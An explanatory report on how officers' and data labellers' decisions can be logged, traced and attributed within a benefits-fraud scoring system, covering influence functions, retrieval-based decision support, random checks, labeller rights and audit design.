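*Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* (Cobbe, Lee and Singh, 2021) sets out what an organisation should consider recording. Its approach comes from English administrative law, in which courts mostly ask whether an official followed a proper process, not whether the outcome was right. A court can do this without knowing how the official's mind works, just as a reviewer can check what data went into a model without understanding its mathematics.

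They divide the process into four stages:

| Stage | Steps | Example from the benefits office |
|---|---|---|
| Commissioning | Procurement, problem definition, impact assessment | What the contract requires the vendor to disclose |
| Model building | Data collection, pre-processing, training, testing | The rule that turns rejected flags into "not fraud" |
| Decision-making | Deployment, use, consequences | What the officer's screen showed |
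| Investigation | Audit, disclosure | Earlier findings about creased pages |

Staff often depart from the manual, so Cobbe, Lee and Singh want organisations to record what actually happens. They also suggest recording the options that people dismissed. A later investigator could then find out if a manager at the software company had turned down a "damaged but readable" category. But Cobbe, Lee and Singh advise against recording everything, because reviewers would struggle to find what matters. Incomplete records can also mislead reviewers about where a problem lies.

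One useful record is the datasheet, a standard set of questions that Gebru and colleagues devised for describing a dataset. The questions cover why the dataset was created, what it contains, how it was collected and cleaned, its intended uses, and who distributes and maintains it. People write the answers, which describe the dataset as a whole. The vendor's datasheet could record that labellers had no category for creased but readable pages, though it wouldn't show whether a particular officer's rejection was in the data. The people who collect data also often can't answer the questions about later steps, because another team does the cleaning.

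### A log that links a click to a later claim

Cobbe, Lee and Singh don't prescribe a list of fields, because the right records depend on the system. To link an officer's click to a later claim, the benefits office would need something like this:

| Event | What the log should store |
|---|---|
| An officer accepts or rejects a flag | Decision number, claim number, staff code, time, model version, score, threshold, what the screen showed, her choice and her reason |
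| The office closes the case | Decision number, whether anyone investigated, what prompted them and what they found |
| The data team builds a dataset | Dataset version, the decision numbers in it, each one's label, the rule that produced the label, and any rows the team dropped and why |
| The team trains a model | Model version, dataset version, training settings, date of first use |
| The model scores a later claim | New claim number, model version, inputs, score, threshold |

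An analyst can start from the decision number and find the dataset version, the model version and every claim that the model scored, or start from a claim and work back to the decision. Labellers' votes would need their own numbers, and the vendor would have to keep those numbers when it merges the answers. Tracing fails if the data team overwrites last year's dataset or deletes rows without noting it.

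Even a complete chain shows an officer only that the office kept her choice and how it used that choice, not what difference the choice made. If the dataset contains 300,000 decisions, the log will show that all of them went into the model that scored the man's claim, and that each officer's click went into every score since.

### Influence in a score made from five records

Data attribution gives each record in a model's training data a number that estimates how much the record contributed to one later result.

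Suppose a simple system scores a claim by averaging the outcomes of the five most similar past claims, with 1 for fraud and 0 for no fraud. If the outcomes are 1, 1, 1, 0 and 0, the score is 0.6. The office flags claims that score 0.5 or more, so it flags this one. If one of the 1s had been a 0, the score would have been 0.4 and the office would not have flagged the claim.

Researchers call the earlier measure leave-one-out influence. It is the score with a record minus the score without it. Without one of the 1s, the remaining outcomes are 1, 1, 0 and 0, which average 0.5, so the office still flags the claim. The record's influence is 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1. Leaving out a 0 instead raises the score to 0.75, so that record's influence is −0.15.

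The choice made by the officer behind one of the 1s was decisive compared with a choice that would have produced a 0, but not compared with having no record of her case. Anyone who tells her what difference she made has to say which comparison they mean.

With 300,000 decisions, the office would have to train its model 300,000 times to calculate every record's influence. At a minute each, that would take about seven months. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) discusses another method, Data Shapley, which uses game theory to divide credit among the records. This method also generally requires repeated retraining.

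### Influence functions

Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, adapted an older statistical technique that avoids the retraining. It works out how the model would respond if one record counted very slightly more, and uses that to estimate the effect of removing the record:

influence of *z* on *t* = −∇L(*t*, θ)ᵀ × H⁻¹ × ∇L(*z*, θ)

- *z* is a training record, such as a past claim and its label.
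- *t* is the test record, here the later claim.
- θ stands for the trained model's parameters.
- L is the loss, which measures how far the model's output is from a record's label.
- ∇L is the gradient of the loss, a list showing how fast the loss rises as each parameter increases. The raised T turns the first list on its side, so that the whole product is a single number.
- H is the Hessian, a table of second derivatives that shows how those slopes change, averaged over all the training records. It reflects how strongly the rest of the data hold the parameters in place. H⁻¹ is its inverse.

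A positive result means that giving *z* more weight would increase the loss on *t*. Removing one of *n* records is the same as cutting its weight by 1/*n*, so the estimated change in loss is the influence divided by *n*, with the sign reversed.

The office doesn't know the true label of an open claim, so it can't calculate the test loss. It can instead use the gradient of the score to calculate a record's influence on the score itself. In the five-record example, the score is the model's only parameter, so its gradient is 1. If the loss is the squared difference between score and label, the loss gradient for a record labeled 1 is 2 × (0.6 − 1) = −0.8, and the Hessian is 2. The influence is therefore 0.8/2 = 0.4. The formula's estimate of the score without that record is 0.6 − 0.4/5 = 0.52, while the actual score would be 0.5.

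Koh and Liang tested the method on a simple statistical model trained to read handwritten digits from 55,000 images. They chose a digit that the model misread and found the 500 training images with the largest estimated influence on how the model read it. They then retrained the model without each of these images in turn, and the estimates closely matched the actual changes.

The mathematics assumes that the loss has a single lowest point and that training has reached it. Simple models can meet these conditions, but large neural networks usually don't. The size of the Hessian is also a problem. A model with a million parameters has a Hessian with a trillion entries, so researchers approximate it for large models.

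### Tests on large models

*Where Did It Go Wrong?* cites several studies that found influence functions fragile and inaccurate on larger networks. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites others in which influence estimates only weakly matched what happened when researchers removed or reweighted large language models' training data.

In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) tested whether attribution methods find the right kind of record. They trained small language models on up to 5.6 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). Then they removed the sentences containing a particular grammatical pattern or fact and trained another model on the rest. If only the original model passed a test item, it had presumably learned the answer from the removed sentences, so a good attribution method should rank those sentences near the top.

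The researchers used three attribution methods to rank about 5 million sentences, and checked the top ten for each test item. For sentences such as "There are few cars", up to 86% of the top ten had the right pattern. The best result was 30% for sentences such as "The boy hurt himself" and 35% for facts. Many of the other sentences in the top ten were still related to the test item. For a fact about Paris and France, a method might pick sentences that mentioned only Paris. An ordinary keyword search found the "himself" sentences perfectly, but did worse than the best attribution method on facts.

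Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, further trained a language model with 4 billion parameters on documents containing invented facts, which it could not have learned anywhere else. When each fact appeared in only one document, a method called TRAK ranked that document first about 90% of the time. When each fact appeared in 50 differently worded documents, fewer than 10% of them were in TRAK's top 50. For another method, EK-FAC, the corresponding figures were 70% and 45%.

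This is a problem for the benefits office because its officers make similar decisions all year. Hundreds of their records may affect the model in the same way, and the methods did badly under these conditions.

Yu and colleagues traced much of the failure to averaging across all the words in a document, which hid the effect of the few that mattered. By changing the loss and counting only the most influential words, they raised the share of correct documents by 35 to 72 percentage points, depending on the method. They also tested the new loss on a separate set of facts by removing the top-ranked documents and retraining. Accuracy dropped by 8% when they removed the documents the original TRAK had picked, and by 40% when they removed those it picked with the new loss, so the revised method was much better at finding documents that mattered.

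These tests take a lot of computing time. Yu and colleagues' main comparison took about 2,400 hours of work by a single graphics processor, the kind of chip that developers use to train models. Sindlinger and colleagues used 1,730 hours, including failed runs. Both teams worked with models much smaller than those behind leading chatbots.

Different methods can also give different answers. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone acting in bad faith could choose the method that supports the claim they want to make. For example, a vendor accused by a client of supplying bad labels could keep trying methods until one attributed the fault to the officers.

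### Systems that look up past decisions

The five-record score doesn't need an attribution method, because anyone can see which five claims it averaged. Systems that look up stored past decisions share this advantage because they keep each decision as a separate record, whereas training blends them all into one set of parameters.

Mazzoni and Failla (2026), in *Incremental Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Human-in-the-Loop Decision Support*, built such a system, called iRAG, around a language model whose parameters never change. It starts with no past decisions and handles each new case in four steps:

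1. The system turns the text of the case into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compares this with the lists for earlier cases.
2. It retrieves up to five similar cases and the decisions on them.
3. The language model reads these precedents and proposes a decision, or abstains if they aren't enough to go on.
4. The system stores the new case with the final decision, so that later cases can draw on it.

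At first, a person makes every decision and doesn't see the model's proposals. Once the proposals match her decisions often enough, the system shows her the proposal and the precedents whenever her decision differs from the model's. If the match rate rises further, the model makes the decisions and refers a case to her only when it abstains, though she can still overrule it.

Mazzoni and Failla tested iRAG on 2,000 artificial customer-support tickets, spread over four quarters. In each of the last three quarters, either 10% or 40% of the tickets repeated an old question whose correct answer had since changed. The staff were simulated too. They included a chief executive who was always right and an intern who gave the previous quarter's answer to questions that had changed. The researchers compared iRAG with a simpler look-up system that used the model's answer unless it abstained:

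| Tickets with changed answers | Errors with iRAG | Errors with the simpler system | Errors by staff alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5.5–7.6% | 5.5% | 11.5% |
| 40% | 9.5–10.5% | 14.0% | 17.2% |

The ranges cover four settings of iRAG. In two of them, older precedents gradually lost weight, which reduced errors on questions whose answers had changed but increased errors on the other questions.

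The results suggest that a gradual handover from people to the model can help when the right answers change often. They may overstate how well iRAG works, because the simulated staff accepted a disputed proposal whenever it was correct, and real officers wouldn't be so reliable. Mazzoni and Failla didn't test whether anyone could use the precedents to trace a mistake. They plan a workshop with real users.

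Tracing could go wrong because each stored record contains the case and the final decision, but not who decided or why, and the model's own decisions go into the same store as people's. Suppose an officer wrongly rejects a flag, the model follows her example in a second claim, and the system then retrieves the second claim as a precedent for a third. Someone who looks into the third claim will find the model's decision and may never find the officer's. To prevent this, the system could store the decision-maker and the precedents with every decision.

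The list of precedents also doesn't show which of them affected the model's answer, but this is much easier to check than in a trained model. An analyst can hide one precedent, let the next most similar case take its place, and run the claim again. Five such runs cover all five precedents, and none of them requires retraining.

### Why a trace is not yet a cause

The effect of one decision may be too small to measure. Training often involves chance, such as the order in which the software reads the records, so two models trained on identical data can give slightly different scores. If one decision among 300,000 shifts a score by less than this difference, comparing the scores with and without it mostly measures chance. Sindlinger and colleagues give this as one reason researchers increasingly question leave-one-out influence, even when it is calculated exactly.

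Another reason is that it can miss the effects of groups. In the five-record example, removing a 1 lowers the score by 0.1. Removing two 1s leaves outcomes of 1, 0 and 0, which average 0.33, lower than the 0.4 predicted by doubling the effect of removing one.

Similar records can also hide each other's influence. Suppose twenty officers learned to accept flags on creased pages from the same trainer, who doesn't appear in the data. If the office leaves out any one officer's decisions, the model still learns the habit from the other nineteen, so each officer seems to have had almost no effect. Sindlinger and colleagues ran into a similar problem when they removed the sentences they could find that contained both names in a fact, along with many that contained only one. The Wikipedia model's accuracy on those facts fell only from 20.5% to 17.3%, perhaps because it could still guess many answers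 from related text.

Deleting a record leaves its effects on later data in place. If the police force in the trafficking example deleted its original tip-off, its model would still predict trafficking at car washes, because the data would still include the enquiry that followed. An attribution method can't show from this data that one record led to the others, but a provenance log could if it recorded what prompted each enquiry.

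The selective labels problem recurs with rejected flags. Suppose one of the 0s in the five-record score stands for a claim that nobody investigated because the officer rejected the flag. Leaving it out gives a score of 0.75. If the officer had accepted the flag, investigators would have recorded either a 0, which keeps the score at 0.6, or a 1, which raises it to 0.8. The average result is 0.66 if 30% of such claims are fraudulent, but that rate can't be estimated from the model's training data.

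The office can learn more by combining these tools. It could use the log to find every accepted flag on a claim with creased pages, retrain the model several times without those decisions, and compare the man's scores. With a small model, this might take an afternoon. The comparison would measure the effect of a shared habit on the existing data, but it wouldn't show what investigators would have found in the files they never opened.

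### Privacy and the surveillance of workers

A log that links an officer's click to a later claim also shows how many claims she handled that morning. Her manager could use it to compare how fast officers work, how often they reject flags, and how often investigators prove them wrong. Managers have legitimate reasons to check some of this. But officers who expect to have to defend every click may choose whatever is easiest to defend, and their choices then go into the training data.

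The records can expose claimants too. Cobbe, Lee and Singh warn that the records may reveal a lot about people, especially those who are marginalised or vulnerable, and may interest the police or surveillance agencies. They recommend recording only what is relevant and proportionate, restricting access, and logging who looks at the records, although this last measure creates another record of what staff do.

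Attribution can turn a log of workers' labels into a score for each worker. Interest in these methods comes partly from the problem of labelling mistakes, which *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) links to the use of non-expert crowd workers on budgets too small for quality checks. In *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, Min, Lee and colleagues (2025) studied labellers who choose the better of two chatbot answers, and used influence functions to estimate which choices made a model worse at matching a small set of trusted examples. They compressed the gradients, which cut the storage for each choice from 160 megabytes to 256 kilobytes and makes the method practical for large datasets.

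When they used it on a published dataset, human reviewers judged 47 of 100 flagged choices to be mislabelled. That makes it useful for deciding what to recheck, but a vendor that docked pay for every flagged choice would also have punished people for the 53 that reviewers did not judge mislabelled. Sindlinger and colleagues warn that influence functions may lead to "unwarranted blame" in this way.

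The trusted examples also determine which labellers appear wrong. If the people who chose them had never seen a rent book, the labeller who recognised rent books would seem to harm the model. Min and colleagues hope labellers could use influence scores to improve their own work, but they tested this only in a simulation with an imaginary expert and an imaginary beginner.

The office could avoid some of these problems by leaving names out of the log, as iRAG does. But then nobody could tell an officer that one of her decisions had become a precedent or turned out to be wrong. As a compromise, the office could log staff codes, keep the list that matches codes to names away from line managers, and give managers only group results. In a team of three, though, a group result may still reveal one officer's habits.

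## Organisational designs that return information to the people who choose

The benefits office's log could link an officer's rejection to someone else's claim a year later, but the officer would learn of this only if somebody read the log and told her. The office also has to decide when to tell her, and what she may do if the data team has misunderstood her decision. Labellers need similar arrangements that work across several companies.

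### Reporting outcomes to officers

Suppose the office sends each officer a monthly list of the flags she accepted and what investigators found about each one. She can open the files and has two weeks to tell the data team if an outcome looks wrong.

People who screen X-ray images for threats sometimes get much faster feedback. Software called Threat Image Projection inserts fictional threats at unpredictable moments and immediately shows the screener whether she caught or missed each one. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, recommends such methods for keeping people alert when real errors are rare, but its TechDispatch issue *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) gives no figures for how much they help. The benefits office could copy the method by mixing in old claims with known outcomes, but it would have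 to mark them in the log so that the data team didn't train the next model on them.

Some labellers get feedback too. *Instance-Level Composed Image Retrieval* (2025) describes an image dataset labelled by salaried staff, whose senior colleagues compared their labels every week and gave them feedback when they found discrepancies. Neither example shows whether a report that arrives months later would improve an officer's decisions.

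A report that covered only accepted flags could even make them worse. In the earlier example, officers would read that, of the people with cash incomes whom they had sent for investigation, 70% were honest, and they might reasonably start rejecting more flags. The report would omit the 30 frauds among the 100 claims whose flags they had rejected.

### Investigating some rejected claims at random

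To find out about those, the office could have a computer pick one in five of the rejected claims and send them to investigators, who wouldn't know that an officer had rejected the flag. The data team would get the results for each claim, and officers would get the totals for their team. With the same 1,000 flagged claims as before, the results would on average be:

| | Cash income | Salaried |
|---|---|---|
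| Rejected claims | 100 | 400 |
| Investigated at random | 20 | 80 |
| Frauds found among these | 6 | 8 |
| Estimated frauds among all rejected claims | 30 | 40 |
| Frauds found among accepted claims | 120 | 10 |
| Estimated fraud rate for all flagged claims | 30% | 10% |

Each randomly chosen claim represents five claims, so the office multiplies the number of frauds it finds by five. When the data team retrains the model, it gives each of these claims a weight of five and drops the other rejected claims.

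This works even if officers use information that isn't in the file. In the version of the example where they telephoned salaried claimants, they picked out 40 of the 50 frauds and left 10 among the 400 rejected claims. A random fifth of the rejected claims would contain two of those 10 frauds on average, so the estimate is again 40 + 2 × 5 = 50 frauds in 500 claims. The office would also have evidence that the calls were worth making, because only one in 40 of the rejected claims was fraudulent, compared with one in ten when officers chose at random.

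Any single sample will differ somewhat from the average. By the usual statistical approximation, the office could be 95% confident that the fraud rate was between about 26% and 34% for cash incomes and between 5% and 15% for salaries. These two ranges don't overlap, unlike the ones it could calculate without random investigations, so the office could tell which group committed more fraud.

The random checks add 100 investigations to the existing 500. About 14 would uncover fraud. A serious objection is that the other 86 would put honest people through an investigation that an officer had decided they didn't need. The office could reduce the harm by continuing to pay claimants during a random check. It could also check one in 20 claims instead of one in five, but it would then find only three or four frauds a year and might need several years of results to learn much.

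A quicker option is to give some rejected claims to a second officer who doesn't know what the first decided. The EDPS describes this as a parallel version of the "four-eyes principle". It takes minutes and spares claimants an investigation, but it only shows whether the two officers agree, and they may share the same bad habit.

The EDPS also discusses sampling, in which staff review a subset of a system's outputs. It warns that these reviews usually come after the decision has taken effect, and that errors in unsampled cases can go unnoticed. It suggests checking high-risk or uncertain cases more often. The benefits office could do that, as long as it recorded each claim's chance of selection and weighted the results accordingly.

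This report proposes investigating rejected flags at random. The DWP has a related practice of mixing control cases with high-risk requests for advances, but an employee's decision, rather than an investigation, settles those cases.

Officers can't game the selection because the computer chooses after they decide. They could still accept every flag to avoid being proved wrong, which is one reason to report results by team. A manager would also learn very little from individual results. If an officer rejected 50 flags, investigators would check about ten, and one fraud among those ten could easily be bad luck.

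### Recording whether anybody checked

An external audit of Viogén, which Spanish police use to assess the risk of domestic violence, found that officers followed the system's recommendations in 95% of cases. The European Data Protection Supervisor points out that this could mean officers trust a good tool or that they have stopped using their own judgement.

The benefits office could find out whether officers had checked a case by giving them more precise choices than "accept" and "reject": "I checked this and agree", "I checked this and disagree" and "I did not check". The data team could then avoid treating unchecked rejections as evidence of honesty, and managers could see when a team had too little time.

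Few people will admit to their employer that they didn't check. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, staff were formally responsible for reviewing automated debt notices to people on welfare. According to the EDPS, many processed the notices without proper review, partly because performance targets rewarded volume over accuracy. Under those targets, staff would probably have ticked "I checked this" as well. The proposed separate fields could work only if officers could safely choose "I did not check".

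Another approach is to ask the officer for her judgement before she sees the system's output. The EDPS recommends considering this for work that isn't urgent, and says that some clinicians who use AI to read scans already work this way. But officers in the benefits office see only flagged claims, so they already know that the model flagged any claim they receive. To use this approach, the office would have to mix in some unflagged claims and not tell officers which ones were flagged.

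### Notice before reuse, and meetings

Before each retraining, the data team could send officers a page describing which decisions it planned to use, how it would label them and what the new model would do. Officers would have two weeks to add a note to a decision or ask the team to leave it out. The officer who recognised the landlord would see that the team was about to record her rejection as "not fraud", and could explain what she had meant. This would take little effort, and the data team would have to write down its labelling rule so that other people could question it.

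This arrangement is also a proposal, and officers could abuse it by asking the team to drop decisions that made them look careless or that would make the model stricter. The team should therefore log every request and its reason, and train the model with and without the disputed decisions to see whether they matter. The notice arrives too late to influence that year's decisions, but officers will remember it the following year, and the ultimatum game experiments suggest that some may then decide differently.

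Some problems are easier to explain in person. In the police project, intelligence officers met patrol officers every week. The project shows that local knowledge can change a plan, but not whether that knowledge reached the model's data. In the benefits office, two officers, an investigator, a member of the data team and the manager who sets the threshold could meet every three months. The data team would bring shifts in the data it couldn't explain, and the officers would bring flags they kept rejecting. The manager would have to answer each question in writing within a month, so that the officers knew what had happened to their suggestions.

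Poland's jobcentres show what such a meeting might uncover. Between 2014 and 2019, an algorithm sorted jobseekers into three categories that determined how much help they received. The EDPS reports that advisers could override the category, but had heavy workloads, little training and no clear guidance on when to do so. Some local managers discouraged or banned overrides because they feared scrutiny from above. An analyst who saw only the log might have concluded that the advisers agreed with the algorithm. An adviser could have corrected that impression, but perhaps not in front of her manager. Staff therefore also need a way to submit questions anonymously.

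### Time, training and blame

Information is of little use to officers who have no time to read it. The EDPS asks organisations to allow enough time for review and to recognise that some judgements take longer than others. For example, confirming that a photograph shows somebody driving takes less time than deciding whether it shows an offence. An officer who reviews 40 flags in a seven-hour day has ten and a half minutes for each. If she also spends a minute and a half per flag recording her reasons, she can review only 35. If her office adds the new fields but keeps the old target, she will have to read the files less carefully.

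The EDPS also recommends training staff on what a system can and can't do, how to override it, and what to look out for. It wants the training to include examples of the system's failures, and cites research in which direct exposure to failures during training made people less likely to defer to automation. The benefits office could take examples from its random investigations and its reports from officers. Working conditions also matter, including stable contracts, fair wages and healthy hours. The EDPS gives the example of content moderators at subcontractors, who must judge disturbing material within seconds, often without counselling.

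Even well-informed staff may not act on what they know if doing so conflicts with their employer's interests. The EDPS describes research by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre with 1,400 professionals in recruitment and lending. Some received recommendations from an AI designed to reduce bias, and others from one that wasn't. They were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and they tended to put the company's interests ahead of fairness. So if the benefits office praises officers mainly for catching fraud, a monthly report on honest claimants may not change their decisions much.

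The EDPS warns organisations against using operators as a fall-back when systems fail. If a controller misses an alert, it says, investigators should ask why the system produced so many alerts and whether the procedures were adequate, not just why the controller didn't act. This is the main safeguard that outcome reports need. When a report shows that an officer wrongly rejected a flag, the office should first look at what her screen showed, what her training covered and how much time she had. The TechDispatch offers no legal interpretation, however, and much of it is recommendations. Officers would be safer if the office's staff policy barred managers from using the reports for discipline, except perhaps in cases of deliberate misconduct.

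### How requesters see labellers

For *The Problems with Proxies* (2024), Rothschild, Wang and colleagues interviewed 52 people in the United States who had commissioned data work through online platforms, 46 of them through Amazon Mechanical Turk. Many had only a vague idea of who did the work. One had "no idea", and others assumed that the workers represented the general public. Requesters rarely thought about the workers when they liked the data, but blamed "bad" workers when they didn't. None of the 52 described an individual worker as "good".

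Because requesters knew so little about the workers, they relied on what Rothschild and colleagues call proxies, indirect signs that somebody is suitable or has done the job properly. One requester considered an approval rating above 95% good, while others required 98% or 99%. The minimum number of completed tasks ranged from 50 to 1,000. Some requesters rejected work that workers finished too quickly, although a person who draws boxes around objects all day will be faster than a researcher who has drawn a few for practice.

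Other requesters rejected answers that differed from the majority's. If the labeller who recognised rent books had completed 1,000 tasks and requesters had rejected 11 of them, all rent books she had labelled correctly, her approval rating would be 98.9%, too low for the strictest requester. She would have a strong reason to copy her colleagues' mistakes, and if she did, the requester would never find out that the instructions were wrong.

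Rothschild and colleagues propose that requesters disclose and explain their criteria, let workers help design them, pay for qualification tests and allow appeals. They also want common standards, independent audits and less reliance on proxies overall. They say these ideas need further study. Most of the requesters interviewed were working on research projects, and students carried out most of the interviews, partly through their own contacts, so the sample doesn't represent all requesters. The proposals would tell labellers how requesters judge them, which is different from telling them what their labels are for.

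### Purpose, questions and refusal

A fuller arrangement for the benefits office's labellers might look like this:

| Arrangement | Who tells whom | When | What the labeller may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement of purpose | The client writes it, and the vendor and platform pass it on unchanged | Before she accepts the task | Decline the task |
| Questions about instructions | She asks, and whoever wrote the instructions answers all the labellers | Within one working day | Set the page aside without losing pay |
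| Refusal | She tells the vendor, without having to give a reason | At any time | Leave with her rating intact and pay for finished work |
| Notice of reuse | The vendor tells her | Before it sells the labels for a new purpose | Object, or refuse similar work in future |

The statement of purpose could be very short: "Your categories will help train software that flags benefit claims for fraud checks. An official reviews each flag." This doesn't name the client or reveal how the model works.

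*Ethics of Data Work* (Yang, Strippel and colleagues, 2025) recommends that academic requesters tell data workers the purpose of the work and how the data will be used. Requesters may explain this at the end, which suits clients who worry that knowing the purpose would bias the labels. Under the paper's principles, researchers remain responsible for workers they hire through a platform or outsourcing firm. The principles were developed in workshops with researchers, practitioners and data workers, and Kauffman, who stopped marking border crossings for GeoHIVE, is a co-author.

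These principles are proposals, but some projects already follow parts of them. For *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a public dataset of people's preferences between AI answers, two vendors obtained every labeller's consent to use the data for training models. In *Activating the Annotator* (2026), researchers told participants beforehand that they would label potentially offensive social media posts, and let them withdraw at any point. Besides the kinds of information given in these projects, the benefits office's labellers would need to know that the model looks for fraud.

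A disclosure can also protect the company more than the worker. *Worker Discretion Advised* (2025) describes sessions where people helped design warnings about sensitive tasks. In one example, a platform asked new workers whether they were willing to see such content, but added that it couldn't fully guarantee they would be shielded from it. The study found that the same design could serve workers' safety, requesters' need for data and the platform's concerns about liability, but that these aims often conflicted. A platform worried mostly about liability might tell everyone that their work "may be used for AI", which wouldn't help anyone choose because it covers almost anything.

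Yang and colleagues recommend that requesters give workers a contact for questions about instructions, stay available at the start of a project and pay for extra work such as finding errors. At £9 an hour, a question that takes two minutes to write costs 30 pence, which is cheap if it leads to a category for creased but readable pages. If labellers earned a fixed fee per question, some would send pointless ones, so it would be better to pay for their time, up to a limit that the vendor could raise for useful reports.

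The best example of refusal comes from DataWorks, an experimental data services firm inside a university. *When Workers Want to Say No* (DiSalvo, Rothschild and colleagues, 2024) describes how the firm hires adults from communities that have had little access to technology careers and trains them on projects for businesses and non-profits. The workers can meet clients, clear up confusion and ask what a project is for. After workshops on how machine learning uses data, they objected to a labelling project they considered harmful and eventually renegotiated its design and how they would carry it out.

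The DataWorks case shows that labellers can improve a project without quitting it if they know its purpose and can speak to the client. But DataWorks pays salaries and health insurance, and the university supplements its income from clients. The case doesn't show that a commercial vendor could afford the same arrangement, or that labellers paid by the task would dare to object. A right to refuse gives those labellers little protection if refusing lowers their approval ratings.

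A client could ask vendors for evidence of these arrangements before signing a contract. *TEDI* (2025), a set of indicators for comparing datasets' documentation, includes questions about whether workers saw a task's full details before accepting it, and whether they could complain and appeal against unfair decisions. The indicators record what the documentation mentions, so a client would still need to ask some of the labellers whether the documentation is accurate.

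### Notice of later reuse

Labellers may care about data reuse even when they are happy with the original task. One participant in Arzberger and colleagues' study felt uncomfortable sharing personal information until somebody reassured her that Prolific would not share her data. A vendor can honestly promise this only if it controls what happens to the data afterwards.

A vendor like Appen, which sells from a catalogue, could email its labellers before selling their work for a new kind of purpose. This proposal would require the vendor to keep contact details for years and link them to particular labels, but Yang and colleagues want requesters to collect as little personal data about workers as possible. A labeller could volunteer an address for this purpose only, and the vendor could store it separately from her labels, with a list of the projects she had worked on.

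By the time she objects, the vendor may have merged her labels with thousands of others or sold them to buyers who trained models on them. It is easier to restrict later uses at the start. The licence for the *Instance-Level Composed Image Retrieval* dataset prohibits surveillance, and its creators promise to respond to reports of misuse and revoke access if necessary. If a vendor put a similar restriction in its sales contracts and told labellers about it before they began, the labellers could rely on it without waiting for an email. Enforcement would still depend on somebody noticing when a buyer broke the rule, which is hard once the labels have been used to train a model.

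## How an audit can test whether data choices are visible

The benefits office could adopt all these arrangements and still not know whether they worked. To find out, auditors could ask an officer what happened to a flag she rejected last March, then compare her answer with the training data.

### Internal, external and investigative audits

Internal auditors work for the organisation but not on the team that built the system. External auditors come from elsewhere, such as an accounting firm, a university or a regulator. Investigative auditors are usually journalists or campaigners, who choose their own questions and don't need an invitation.

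| Audit | What the auditors can usually see | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Internal | Logs, training data, the model and the staff | They work for the organisation they are judging |
| External | The system's outputs, plus whatever the organisation shares or the law requires | The organisation may choose what they see |
| Investigative | Public documents, replies to freedom of information requests, leaks and interviews | Access can take years |

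*Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020) explains that companies often treat training data as a trade secret, so outsiders can test only a system's outputs. That can be enough to find unfairness. One external audit of face-analysis software found very different error rates for darker-skinned women and lighter-skinned men. But outputs alone don't show whether a labeller's choice contributed to the difference.

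To trace a data choice, auditors need the logs, old versions of the dataset and model, and the people who made the choices. Even the benefits office's internal auditors might not have access to these at the labelling vendor. According to Raji and colleagues, internal auditors in finance typically have unrestricted access to outsourced operations as well. The office would have to write a similar right of access into its contracts.

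### An internal audit in five stages

Raji and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google, borrowed from aerospace, medicine and finance to design an internal audit with five stages:

1. **Scoping.** Auditors review what the system is for and whom it could harm.
2. **Mapping.** They list everyone involved, interview the people who build the system and start a list of ways it could fail.
3. **Collecting documents.** They check that records such as datasheets exist, and may make the team write any that are missing.
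4. **Testing.** They try to provoke failures, and rank each risk by its likelihood and severity.
5. **Reflection.** They compare the results with the organisation's stated principles and agree a plan of repairs, or recommend abandoning the project.

The auditors keep all the documents in a "design history file", an idea from medical devices, so that somebody can later reconstruct the main decisions. Raji and colleagues illustrate the procedure with an imaginary consultancy and its two clients, one wanting a photo booth that detects smiles and the other a tool to screen for child abuse. They don't report an audit of a real product.

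The procedure takes place before launch, when operators have not yet made any decisions to examine. The benefits office would have to repeat it after each retraining. Later work partly addresses these limits. Cobbe and colleagues' framework for reviewable decisions extends record-keeping to a system's use and its consequences. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends asking staff for reasons when they agree with a system, as well as when they disagree, and auditing a sample of the agreements for rubber-stamping.

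### Tracing in both directions

To audit data choices in the benefits office, the auditors could start by drawing 60 recent claims at random themselves, rather than having the office draw them. For each claim, they would find the model version that scored it and pick one record at random from that version's training data. They would then look for the officer's decision behind the record, the rule that turned the decision into a label, the labellers' votes on the documents and the instructions the labellers had.

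If all 60 traces succeed, the auditors can be 95% confident that fewer than about 5% of such traces would fail. (For *n* successes and no failures, this upper limit is roughly 3/*n*.) If many fail at the same place, such as the vendor's file with its single label per page, the office knows which record to ask for. A complete trace doesn't show whether the choice changed the score.

Tracing backwards from a claim can't reach deleted records, such as a page that the vendor removed, because nothing in the dataset refers to them. So the auditors would also draw 60 old actions from the original logs, including officers' rejections, labellers' votes and the data team's deletions, and follow each one forward. They could find that a rejection became "not fraud" without an investigation, or that the vendor had deleted every page by the labeller who recognised rent books. They wouldn't find copies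 that the vendor had sold to other clients, unless it kept a record of its sales.

### A second officer who can't see the flag

Next, the auditors would test how much the flag influences officers. They could take 200 flagged claims, hide the flag and score on a random half, and mix in some unflagged claims so that officers couldn't guess which of the unmarked claims had been flagged. A second group of officers would then decide which claims deserved an investigation, without knowing what the first officers had decided.

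Suppose officers chose to investigate 50 of the 100 claims with a visible flag and 35 of the 100 without one. Seeing the flag would appear to have added 15 investigations. With groups this small, the margin of error is about 14 investigations either way, so the auditors would want a larger sample before relying on the result. The test also can't show which decisions were right. An officer who sees the flag may defer to it too readily, or may notice a real problem she would have missed.

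The unflagged claims test for a different mistake, which is missing a problem that the software didn't point out. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) calls this an error of omission, as opposed to an error of commission, when people follow wrong advice. If the second officers wanted to investigate several unflagged claims, investigators could check whether the model was missing fraud.

### What override rates can show

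The auditors can use the office's existing log to calculate how often each officer rejects a flag. But comparing these rates can mislead if officers handle different mixes of claims. In the earlier example, officers rejected 20% of flags on cash-income claims and 80% of those on salaried claims. An officer with 80 flagged cash-income claims and 20 flagged salaried ones would reject 32 flags. A colleague with the opposite mix would reject 68, even though both treated each type of claim the same way. The auditors should therefore compare officers within each type of claim.

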